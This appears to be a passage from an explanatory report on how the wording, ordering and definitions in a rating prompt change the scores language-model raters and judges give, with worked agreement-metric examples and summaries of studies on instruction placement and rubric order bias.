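# How prompt wording, order and definitions change the ratings a language model gives

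## What a rating prompt contains and how a change in ratings is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. The text a person supplies is the prompt. A prompt can request a rating, such as a mark for an essay, a yes or no on whether a letter expresses gratitude, or a choice between two chatbot replies. A language model used this way is a model rater. The quality being measured, such as gratitude or coherence, is the construct, and the item to rate is the input text.

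Researchers and companies treat these ratings as data, much as they would marks from trained readers. That works only if the ratings depend much more on the texts than on the phrasing of the request, and researchers disagree about whether they do. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) found that labels hardly depended on the exact prompt. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025) found that labels changed a lot with wording, especially for psychological constructs that a reader has to infer. The findings probably differ partly because the teams changed different things in their prompts and measured the effect differently.

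### Where model raters work

Language models are commonly used to score essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared human scores with those several open models gave to 24,728 persuasive essays by American school students, on a scale of 1 to 6. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 such studies, in which the reported agreement ranged from none to nearly perfect.

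Text labelling works the same way, except that the model assigns categories instead of marks. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a model judge whether one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations seemed related to paid work. No person read the messages, though the team checked the prompt against human judgements on a public set of conversations. Their estimate that non-work messages grew from 53% to 73% of the total in a year therefore depends on how one short prompt defined "work".

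Researchers call the rater a judge when it rates another model's output. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) used two small models to score 1,000 chatbot responses from 0 to 4 against a written rubric, and collected 30 scores per response from each model.

### The parts of a rating prompt

Here is a short prompt for rating gratitude, made up for illustration. The right-hand column, from top to bottom, is the whole prompt.

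| Part | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced reader of personal letters. |
| Task instruction | Rate how much gratitude the writer expresses. |
| Construct definition | Gratitude means thankfulness to someone or something for a benefit. Pleasure at a good outcome does not count by itself. |
| Scale | Use a whole number from 1 (none) to 5 (the main theme). |
| Example | "My sister drove all night to help me move, and I have never forgotten it" gets a 4. |
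| Input text | Text: {text} |
| Output format | Answer with the number only. |

The braces mark where software inserts each letter in turn. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, sorted the contents of 2,163 such templates from open-source applications into a similar list of parts: role, directive, workflow, context, examples, output format and constraints. Their list has no separate entry for a construct definition, which makes sense because most of those applications look up information, edit text or write code. The definition matters more in a rating prompt, where it does the job of a codebook, the written set of definitions, rules and examples that research teams prepare for people who label texts.

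Few real prompts contain all seven parts. Asirvatham and colleagues give a one-line prompt: "Rate how optimistic this speech is about technology on a 0–100 scale." It has an instruction, a scale and the name of a construct, but no definition. The base prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and several more qualities without defining them, and the model is told to give one number from 1 to 10 for all of them together.

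A prompt can also combine the definition of an attribute with the description of its scale. In their study of speeches in Congress, Asirvatham and colleagues defined optimism about technology by describing what earns a high or a low rating. A speech rates low if it treats technology as a threat, and also if it ignores technology. Nobody could infer from the word "optimistic" alone that both kinds of speech should rate low.

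Now take the gratitude prompt and move the task instruction behind the input text:

> You are an experienced reader of personal letters. Gratitude means thankfulness to someone or something for a benefit. Pleasure at a good outcome does not count by itself. Use a whole number from 1 (none) to 5 (the main theme). "My sister drove all night to help me move, and I have never forgotten it" gets a 4. Text: {text} Rate how much gratitude the writer expresses. Answer with the number only.

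Every word survives. Only the instruction placement differs, so a person would regard the two prompts as the same request. Removing the definition is another matter:

> You are an experienced reader of personal letters. Rate how much gratitude the writer expresses. Use a whole number from 1 (none) to 5 (the main theme). "My sister drove all night to help me move, and I have never forgotten it" gets a 4. Text: {text} Answer with the number only.

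Suppose the letter reads, "The operation went well and I am home again, so happy." Under the full prompt the right rating is 1, because the writer thanks nobody. Under the shorter prompt nothing rules out a 2 or a 3. The shorter prompt is close to an underspecified prompt, one that identifies the task but gives little or no information on how to decide. Some of that information has not been removed, because its example still gives a little.

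### Why the rating can change

Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function that takes a string of words and gives a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word). For a rating from 1 to 5, the probabilities that matter are those of the five possible ratings. Anglin and colleagues explain that, in labelling, these probabilities depend on all the preceding words, so a change to the prompt changes the probability of each answer.

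Whether a reworded instruction changes the recorded rating depends on how close the probabilities of the top ratings are. Suppose that for one letter the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.20, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.04, so the most probable rating, 3, is recorded. If the rewording shifts 0.04 of probability from 3 to 4, the recorded rating becomes 4, a full point higher, while the probability-weighted average rises only from 3.11 to 3.15. The same rewording would not change the rating of a letter with a probability of 0.97 on the rating 1.

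Identical prompts can give different answers too. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks a token from the probabilities. Above zero, it draws one at random, weighted by probability. At zero, it should always take the most probable token, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically". In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the exact same prompt at temperature zero still produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

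Those figures are for whole written outputs, which count as different if even one word changes. A single number should vary less, since short answers vary less in this way, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), as do answers with probabilities near 0 or 1. But ratings can still vary. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked judges twice, with the same prompt, to rate the coherence of each summary from 1 to 5. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating for all 250 summaries, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for only 67%. Some ratings that differ after a prompt is edited would have differed anyway, so repeat agreement, the rate at which an identical prompt returns the same answer, serves as a baseline.

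### Measuring the change

Four texts get the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 under prompt A, and 3, 4, 5 and 5 under prompt B. How much the prompt mattered depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Value for the four texts |
|---|---|
| Mean shift | +0.75 (from 3.5 to 4.25) |
| Exact agreement | 25% |
| Correlation | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.70 |

**Mean shift** is the average of the second rating minus the first. The same calculation with human scores in place of prompt A's ratings gives a model's bias, which is its tendency to rate higher or lower than humans do. Opposite changes cancel, so the mean shift can be zero even if every rating changed. The mean absolute difference avoids this problem by ignoring the direction of each change.

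**Exact agreement** is the share of texts with identical ratings. In this example, only the last text's ratings match. The measure treats a difference of one point the same as a difference of four, so some researchers also report the share of texts whose ratings are within one point of each other, which is 100% here.

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. A constant offset does not affect it. If prompt B had added one point to every text's rating, the correlation would be 1 and exact agreement would be zero. Li and colleagues prefer kappa because correlation can be high when actual agreement is low.

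**Cohen's kappa** discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the chance agreement. Here prompt A uses each of its four ratings once, while prompt B uses 3 once, 4 once and 5 twice. Randomly paired ratings would match on 3 with probability 1/16, on 4 with probability 1/16 and on 5 with probability 1/8, or 1/4 in total. The observed agreement is also 1/4, so kappa is 0. The discount matters most when one label is much more common than the others. If a judge answers "yes" to 95% of items in each of two independent runs, the runs would agree on about 90% of items by chance.

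Researchers who study essay scoring mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. The average squared difference between the two sets of ratings is 0.75, and it would be 2.5 if the ratings were paired at random, so kappa is 1 − 0.75/2.5, or 0.70. Li and colleagues count 0.61 to 0.80 as good agreement. For the same eight numbers, then, agreement is no better than chance on one version of kappa and good on the other.

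Neither set of ratings is wrong. Whether switching prompts matters, and which measure to judge it by, depends on how the ratings will be used. For someone who only wants to rank the texts, switching changes almost nothing apart from a tie at the top. But someone who rated last year's letters with prompt A and this year's with prompt B would report a rise in gratitude of three quarters of a point that came entirely from the change of prompt.

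Two further measures need human labels. **Accuracy** is the share of a model's labels that match the human ones. **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of texts the model marked "yes" that humans also marked "yes", and recall is the share of texts humans marked "yes" that the model also marked "yes". Suppose a rating of 4 or more counts as "grateful", and human readers apply that label to the third and fourth texts only. With prompt A, the model labels exactly those two texts "grateful" and scores 1 on both measures. With prompt B, it also labels the second text "grateful", so its accuracy falls to 0.75, its precision to two thirds and its F1 to 0.8. F1 is useful when a label is rare. If 5 letters in 100 express gratitude, a model that always answers "no" has 95% accuracy but an F1 of 0.

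The measures can also change by different amounts in real scoring. Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, either a bare scale or the full scoring guide. On the school essays, the guide raised weighted kappa against the human scores modestly, from 0.53 to 0.60, but raised exact agreement from 17% to 47%. Part of the rise in exact agreement may be due to the format of the model's answers. If every score were a whole number, the 83% that didn't match under the bare prompt would each be off by at least a point, so the average error would be at least 0.83. The reported average error is 0.73, so the bare prompt must have produced some fractional scores, or some unusable answers that were counted as mismatches.

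In a second collection of essays by English learners, the guide lowered weighted kappa for grammar from 0.20 to 0.16 but raised exact agreement from 7.3% to 12.5%. The model also scored grammar slightly less harshly, averaging 0.95 points below the human scores instead of 1.04. A likely explanation is that the spread of the model's scores shrank from 0.54 to 0.37 (the human spread was 0.69), so the scores separated good grammar from bad less well even though they were slightly closer to the human scores on average.

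Different measures of a change in ratings can improve together. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT-4.1 guess the 0-to-10 ratings of baseball fans from 9,961 written comments. Adding steps to the prompt for weighing good points against bad ones raised exact agreement from 36% to 39% and agreement within one point from 67% to 69%, and slightly reduced the average error. But the guesses were still 0.83 points too low on average, which you can't see from either agreement rate.

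### Stability and correctness

The four-text example doesn't show which prompt is better. If careful human readers would give 3, 4, 5 and 5, then prompt B's ratings are all correct and the change is an improvement. Agreement between two prompts measures stability, and a stable rater can be wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately designed their benchmark so that a judge that gets every item wrong, but in the same way under both wordings, receives a perfect stability score.

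Two prompts can also produce the same accuracy but different labels. Suppose a model labels 100 texts yes or no under each prompt and gets 80 right each time. If the errors fall on different texts, up to 40 labels differ between the prompts. A study that reports only accuracy would find no effect of the prompt, even though the label of a particular text may depend on which prompt was used.

In *From Traces to Measures* (2024), Simons, Wong and colleagues use psychology's older distinction between reliability (whether a set of ratings captures anything consistently) and validity (whether it captures the intended construct). They recommend checking reliability first, because noisy ratings will correlate poorly with everything else. They also warn against treating human ratings as the truth, because those ratings are also an imperfect indicator of the construct, and a model tuned to reproduce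 them exactly would reproduce their biases too.

Agreement with the average human rating varies with the construct. In tests by Asirvatham and colleagues, GPT-5's politeness ratings correlated at only about 0.55 with the average human rating, but individual annotators matched the average of the other annotators less well than the model did.

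## The instruction before or after the text

Rating prompts used in practice differ in where they put the instruction. The base prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* puts all the instructions first, then the user's query and the chatbot's response, and ends with a short label for the judgement. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* opens with a task description but puts the scoring rubric after the response. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) puts the instructions before two competing answers, then repeats the sentence about the answer format.

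Developers' advice differs too. An OpenAI help page recommends putting instructions at the beginning of the prompt. For documents of about 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Long context prompting tips* recommends putting the documents near the top and the query, instructions and examples below them. Anthropic reports that putting queries at the end improved responses by up to 30% in its tests. Neither recommendation is specific to ratings.

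### How order can affect the answer

A language model turns each token in a prompt into a long list of numbers, then updates that list layer by layer, using attention to mix in information from other tokens. Most current models use causal attention, which lets a token take in information only from the tokens before it. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this as *h*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), where *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the tokens up to position *t* and *h*ₜ is the list of numbers at that position. The model computes the probabilities for its answer from the list at the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt.

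The letter in the earlier example reads, "The operation went well and I am home again, so happy." If the instruction and the definition of gratitude come before the letter, the numbers the model computes for "happy" can reflect the request to rate gratitude and the sentence that rules out mere pleasure. If the instruction and definition come after the letter, those numbers are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about gratitude, optimism or spelling. But the numbers for the words of the definition can then reflect the letter, which they can't in the first order, and the definition comes right before the answer.

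So order can matter, but we can't tell from this account which order is better. That depends on whether it helps the task more to process the text in light of the instruction or the instruction in light of the text.

The same rule gives people a financial reason to put instructions first. Since the numbers a model computes for the opening of a prompt don't depend on what follows, software can compute them once and reuse them for every text, a technique called prompt caching. It can't do this for a rubric that comes after each new text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, for a judge called Luna, caching cut the cost of a run that applied the whole rubric at once from $1.46 to $1.01, and of a run that judged each criterion separately from $3.45 to $1.84.

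### Tests of the left-to-right account

Ok and Lee tested the account on reading comprehension. They gave multiple-choice questions about short passages to 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). On average, the models answered 69.3% correctly when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. The scoring compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a rambling answer couldn't count as an error.

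Ok and Lee considered two other explanations for why models are more accurate when the passage comes before the options, and their results count against both. Models may have seen more passage-first prompts during training, particularly during the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. But the accuracy gap was 14.7 points before that later training and 14.1 after it, and adding up to five solved examples to options-first prompts raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Models might also forget the options while processing the passage. But when asked to repeat the options, they succeeded 94.7% of the time with the options first and 93.5% with the passage first.

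Models without the one-way restriction had a much smaller gap. It was 2.3 points in Flan-T5, where every token of the prompt can draw on every other. In older BERT-type models it was 0.02 points, but an appendix suggests that these models were close to guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. Two unusual designs provide better evidence. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model whose tokens can draw on later tokens in the same block, had almost no gap, while FalconMamba, which works from left to right without attention, had a gap of 18.5 points.

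When Ok and Lee copied the numbers for the options from the stronger order into the weaker one, accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points, a little over half of the gap between the two orders. Causal attention therefore looks like a major cause, though a good part of the gap remains unexplained.

Repeating the entire prompt is a broader version of the same test, because every part of the second copy comes after the whole of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried it on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of 70 tests and a significant loss in none. The significance threshold was lenient (*p* < 0.1), but chance alone would give three or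 four improvements and about as many losses. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected from the account. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help.

Repetition helped most on a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to test it, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. In *PARTREP* (2026), repeating only the least predictable tokens kept most of the benefit of full repetition while using 59% of the memory for stored tokens.

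Order should matter less when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. The results mostly support this. Ok and Lee found a gap of 11.8 points between the two orders in Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 2.0 when the model reasoned step by step. In their small models the gap halved to 7.5 points, but this is harder to interpret because accuracy was also lower in both orders and the scoring method changed. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt made little difference to models that reasoned first, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties.

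Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, put an instruction before or after the question in problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged 64 attempts at each problem. Scores changed by less than 2 percentage points, and were usually slightly better with the instruction after the question. Repeating an identical run changed the AIME scores by up to 1.4 points, so much of this effect could be noise. Moving this instruction was also a weak test of order, because it told the model to think step by step and put the answer in a box. Unlike a definition of gratitude, it has no bearing on what the right answer is.

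### Large losses on short texts

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found far larger effects on texts about a sentence long. They studied open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared instruction placement in five of them. Each model labelled the same 500 examples from each benchmark with each prompt template. In AG News, the task is to sort news items into four topics, and in SST-2 it is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

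One template put the instruction and the list of labels before the text and the request for an answer after it. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared it with the average of three other templates, which they describe as keeping the instruction next to the question. The last column below, calculated for this report from their figures, is a lower bound on the loss relative to the worst of the three.

| Benchmark | Model | Average of three templates | Instruction moved ahead | Loss | Least possible loss against any one template |
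|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.276 | 0.471 | 0.34 |
| AG News | Phi-4-mini | 0.818 | 0.474 | 0.344 | 0.28 |
| AG News | Gemma-3-4B | 0.787 | 0.338 | 0.449 | 0.36 |
| AG News | Mistral-7B | 0.739 | 0.416 | 0.323 | 0.22 |
| AG News | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.232 | 0.22 |
| SST-2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.842 | 0.620 | 0.222 | 0.13 |
| SST-2 | Phi-4-mini | 0.921 | 0.860 | 0.061 | 0.02 |
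| SST-2 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.923 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.39 |
| SST-2 | Mistral-7B | 0.884 | 0.434 | 0.450 | 0.35 |
| SST-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.065 | 0.00 |

The 95% confidence interval for the loss excludes zero in all ten rows. On MNLI, a test of how two sentences are logically related, the interval excludes zero for only two of the five models. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks of harder multiple-choice questions, moving the instruction changed accuracy by at most 0.063 in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, but didn't test, that a lone sentence separated from its instruction could be something to classify or to continue, while the purpose of a longer question is clear from its text.

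Averaging three templates could hide a bad one among them. If one of the three did as badly as the template with the instruction moved ahead, it would be doubtful that placement explains the low score. The paper also reports the difference between the best and worst of the four templates, which is enough to check this. For Llama on AG News, that difference is 0.536. The moved instruction scored 0.276 and must be the worst of the four, because the other three could not otherwise average 0.747. The best template therefore scored 0.812, and even if two of the three scored that high, the third must have scored at least 0.617. On AG News, the moved instruction did much worse than every other template with every model. On SST-2 the same is true for three models, but with Phi and Qwen the moved instruction may have done only negligibly worse than the worst of the others.

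The calculation doesn't show that placement caused the loss, because the templates differ in other ways. The paper prints only the ones for the multiple-choice questions:

| Template | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction moved ahead | "Choose the correct answer:" and the list of labels | "Correct answer letter:" |
| Paraphrase | A request to answer the question | A request for the letter only, then "Answer:" |
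| Three examples | A request to choose from the options, then three solved examples | "Answer:" |
| Implicit | Nothing | "The answer is:" |

"Adjacent" is a poor description of the last three templates. The paraphrase has instructions on both sides of the question, the template with examples puts the examples between the instruction and the question, and the implicit template has no instruction. If the classification templates are similar, the comparison varies wording, examples and whether there is an instruction, as well as placement.

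These templates also suggest a simpler reason for the small effect on multiple-choice questions. In those prompts, the answer options are part of the question and stay with it, so only the bare letters move ahead. In a classification prompt, the list of labels contains the choices themselves. Moving it ahead of the text resembles Ok and Lee's weaker order, in which the model's representation of the options can't include information from the passage. The contrast between the benchmarks may therefore depend more on what was moved than on text length or the amount of reasoning required.

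The scoring is also a problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it, or its last line, began with the right letter. Mistral's accuracy of 0.434 on SST-2 is suspicious, since random guessing on 500 sentences would score that low only about twice in a thousand tries. Answers that the scoring method couldn't read could explain it. If Mistral's readable answers were still 88.4% correct, about half of its answers would have to be unreadable to produce 0.434. Gemma's 0.488 doesn't need this explanation, because guessing would produce it, as would always giving the same label if the two labels were equally common.

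Karmakar and Chatterjee found this kind of failure elsewhere in their study. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy appeared to fall from 0.796 to 0.142 because the models put the answer letter inside a sentence. Searching the same answers for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the score to 0.755, and forcing each model to finish with a single letter raised it to 0.808. The rescoring they report is for ARC-Challenge, so it doesn't settle what happened on SST-2 and AG News.

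*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for poor results with underspecified prompts: a model can complete the task internally and still fail to output the answer. Missing ratings and wrong ratings call for different remedies. A missing rating is easy to notice and often easy to repair, whereas a wrong but readable one goes into the data.

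*How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026), a smaller study of placement, also used AG News. It always put the instruction before the text, either ahead of the solved examples or between them and the text. Putting it next to the text raised accuracy on AG News from 78.8% to 82.4%. The average over six datasets rose from 69.3% to 72.1%, although accuracy on one fell by 5.7 points. The largest gain, 8.9 points on a dataset called CB, may be only five items, since both percentages fit a test set of 56. Distance between the instruction and the text therefore seems to lower accuracy by a few points at most. Most of the losses Karmakar and Chatterjee found probably come from something else, such as the position of the labels, the wording or the scoring.

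### Longer texts

When the input is long, an instruction at the start is far from the answer. Mao and colleagues tested the effect of the instruction's position by filling templates with questions and reference material on topics such as medicine and code. They put the developer's instruction either before or after the material, and the user's question came last in both versions. Two people scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instruction. Moving the instruction after the material raised the average score from 3.72 to 4.63 for Llama 3 70B and from 4.26 to 4.60 for GPT-4o. The advantage grew with the length of the material.

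Scores for how well the answers addressed the user's question changed less, by 0.32 points for Llama and 0.09 for GPT-4o, probably because the question stayed in the same place. The result counts against common practice, since Mao and colleagues found that developers usually put the instruction at the beginning. But both models are now old, and the version of Llama tested could handle only about 8,000 tokens.

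Ok and Lee also link the size of the order effect to passage length. The gap was 6 to 7 points on two sets of questions with passages of about 70 tokens, and 21 to 25 points on two sets with passages of about 195 and 305 tokens. But the gap was larger at 195 than at 305, and overall, accuracy with the passage last was nearly the same as with no passage. If that holds within each set, the gap is the benefit of having a usable passage, and length may not explain it. On SciQ, one of the sets with short passages, the models got 87% right with the passage last and 94% with it first, so a usable passage could add only 7 points. A rating always depends on the text, so the order effect may be large even when the text is short.

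Position effects were already inconsistent in 2023. *BAMBOO* (2023) placed the instruction before a long text, after it or in both places. Models often failed to follow an instruction placed only at the start of texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, but the best position varied with the task and the model. In *Unified Text Structuralization with Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), moving the instruction only slightly reduced GPT-3's performance at extracting facts from biographies. *Do prompt positions really matter?* (2023) tested a small model, T5-Large, on SST-2, with the sentence either before or after the word "Answer:". Accuracy was higher with the sentence before that word when the researchers trained the model on 16 examples, and with the sentence after it when they only showed the examples in the prompt. Accuracy varied so much between runs that neither difference is reliable.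 These studies are weak evidence about current models, many of which accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### System message or user message

Chat models usually receive a system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and a user message, which contains the current request. A scoring guide can go in either. Moving it from the end of the system message to the start of the user message hardly changes the word order, so any effect on the ratings must come largely from how the model learned to treat the two kinds of message.

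Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, compared the two positions for a block of rules about an essay, such as its length, its first word and words it had to avoid. The user-message version put the rules ahead of the essay task and left the system message empty. A program checked each rule. With 160 rules, moving them to the user message changed the share that each model obeyed as follows:

| Model | Change in rules obeyed (percentage points) |
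|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

The smallest of these differences, 1.8 points, is doubtful. Each placement had only 80 essays per model, and the difference is statistically distinguishable from zero only if every rule check counts as an independent observation. The checks aren't independent, because an essay that goes wrong can break many rules at once. For example, Gemini sometimes produced a fragment of what appeared to be its internal checking of the rules instead of an essay, which would break many of them.

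Few scoring guides have close to 160 rules. With 80 or more, almost no essay satisfied all of them in either position. Eliav estimated how many rules each model could be given before compliance fell steeply. For Haiku the estimate was 98 in the system message and 104 in the user message, and for Gemini it was 82 and 46. A guide with a dozen rules is well below all of these, so its placement may matter less, although following a scoring guide differs from following rules about an essay's form.

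*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) tested solved examples rather than rules and found a more regular pattern. Five examples at the start of the system message gave the most consistent gains over a prompt without examples, on benchmarks that included AG News. Examples at the end of the user message often did worse. But the best position again depended on the model and the task. With the examples in the late position, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 21.5% to 88%.

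### Evidence on ratings

None of these studies moved only the instruction in a prompt that asks a large current model for a rating on a scale. Most tested other tasks. Ok and Lee, Leviathan and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues tested question answering, and Eliav tested essay writing. Karmakar and Chatterjee's AG News and SST-2 results are closer to rating because they concern labelling, but their labels have no order and their models are small.

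*How Confident Is the First Token?* includes SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of a film-review sentence on five levels. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 51.5% when the instruction was next to the text. This small change doesn't show that the ratings were stable, because anywhere from 1% to 98% of the sentences could have received a different rating with those same two figures.

The other comparison, *Sample Design Engineering* (2024), measured agreement on customer reviews with weighted kappa and found that putting the instruction first was consistently better than putting it last. The models had received extra training on several hundred labelled examples in the chosen format, so they had a chance to learn either order. The paper suggests that words close to the instruction get more task-related attention, and that reviewers tend to state their main opinion at the start. An instruction placed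 first would then be next to the most informative part of the review. If that is right, the better position for a rating prompt could depend on the kind of text. Putting the instruction at the end might work better for an essay that reaches its judgement in the last paragraph.

For now, predictions about a large model's ratings have to come from other tasks. The left-to-right account implies that placement should matter most when a model gives a number immediately, and less when it reasons first. It also implies that a detailed scoring guide might work better after the text, much as Ok and Lee's answer options did, because the model has to match the description of each level to the text. A bare scale from 1 to 5 gives it little to match. Researchers could test both predictions with prompts like the gratitude prompt and its reordered version, provided they also measure repeat agreement.

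## The order of scores, criteria and reasons

Researchers have tested how order inside the rating request affects ratings, so this evidence is more direct. They left the input text in place and changed the order of the score descriptions, the order of the criteria, the numbering of the scale, or whether the model gave its reasons before or after its score.

### Score descriptions as answer options

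Many rubrics describe each score on its own line, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", and the model chooses the line that best fits the text. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this as a multiple-choice question. Language models often favour answer options in a particular position, so they might also favour the first or last line of a rubric. This bias is hard to detect with an ordinary rubric because the last line is always the highest score, and a model that often chooses it may simply be rating good texts.

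*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already compared ascending, descending and random score orders. Xu and colleagues also balanced the positions. Each judge scored every text ten times, with the scores listed in five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appeared twice in every position, always with the same description. A judge that gives a summary a 4 in every order will therefore choose each position twice, and any judge with no position preference will choose each position 20% of the time.

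The table shows how often six open models chose the first and last lines on two of the four datasets, SummEval (news summaries) and HANNA (stories).

| Judge | SummEval, first line | SummEval, last line | HANNA, first line | HANNA, last line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
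| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first line, Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. On SummEval, at least 11% of Gemma-3-27B's choices would have to change to bring the last line's share down to 20%.

Most changes to the prompt's wording did little to reduce the judge's order-based preference. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the preference almost as strong as before, and rewriting the list as prose made it 21% stronger. The most effective change was adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale, which reduced the preference by only about a third.

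Averaging over the ten orders cancels the position preference by construction. It also detectably raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.02 to 0.08, compared with ten runs of the usual order. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging helps only strongly biased judges, but their results only loosely support this. The correlation rose by 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B on SummEval, where the model had little bias, and did not rise for Gemma-3-12B on HANNA, where the bias was clear.

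Ten random orders worked about as well as the ten balanced ones, so exact balance isn't necessary. Ten orders aren't necessary either, since three gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, because at temperature zero the judge nearly always returned the same whole number. Part of the benefit may therefore come from finer scores. Averaging over different orders can give a score such as 3.4, which separates texts that would otherwise tie at 3.

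When Xu and colleagues ranked four competing texts, the winner under the averaged scores differed from the winner under the usual order in 15% to 41% of cases. With four texts and whole-number scores from 1 to 5, several texts will often tie for first place under the usual order, and averaging will break the tie. That would explain why even GPT-OSS-120B's winner changed in 21% to 38% of cases. These figures therefore probably overstate how often a new order reverses a judge's clear preference.

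### The order of the criteria

When a prompt requests several scores at once, the order of the criteria can change the scores. Xu and colleagues asked language models to score each summary on four criteria or each story on six, from 1 to 5 and without an explanation, and rotated the order of the criteria. Position affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. A criterion's average score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its highest- and lowest-scoring positions, and by as much as 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. When the same model rated how engaging stories were, its scores averaged 0.52 points above that criterion's overall average when the criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

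A judge can be sensitive to one kind of order and not the other. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference among score lines, but it still had an average gap of 0.25 on the stories and 0.30 on the summaries. The mechanism may be different, because the model writes its scores one after another and each score can draw on the ones before it.

Human raters have a related problem called the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives this as a reason to judge each criterion in a separate request. Doing so also removes any effect of the order of the criteria, but it takes more requests.

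Criteria order also mattered for much longer texts. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to score AI-written research reports with a median length of about 9,600 tokens. One team, RSLIR, used DeepSeek V4 Flash and made a separate request for each broad dimension, such as insight, which contained several criteria. The team found that changing the order of the criteria moved the scores far more than repeating the same prompt did, so it averaged the scores from the original and reversed orders.

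RSLIR came first overall, with a rank correlation of 0.707 with the reference scores. This doesn't show how much the averaging helped, because the runner-up reached 0.702 with a different model and an automatically improved prompt, and the overview doesn't give the size of the order effect. The comparison with repeated runs does rule out random variation as the cause of that effect.

### The numbers on the scale

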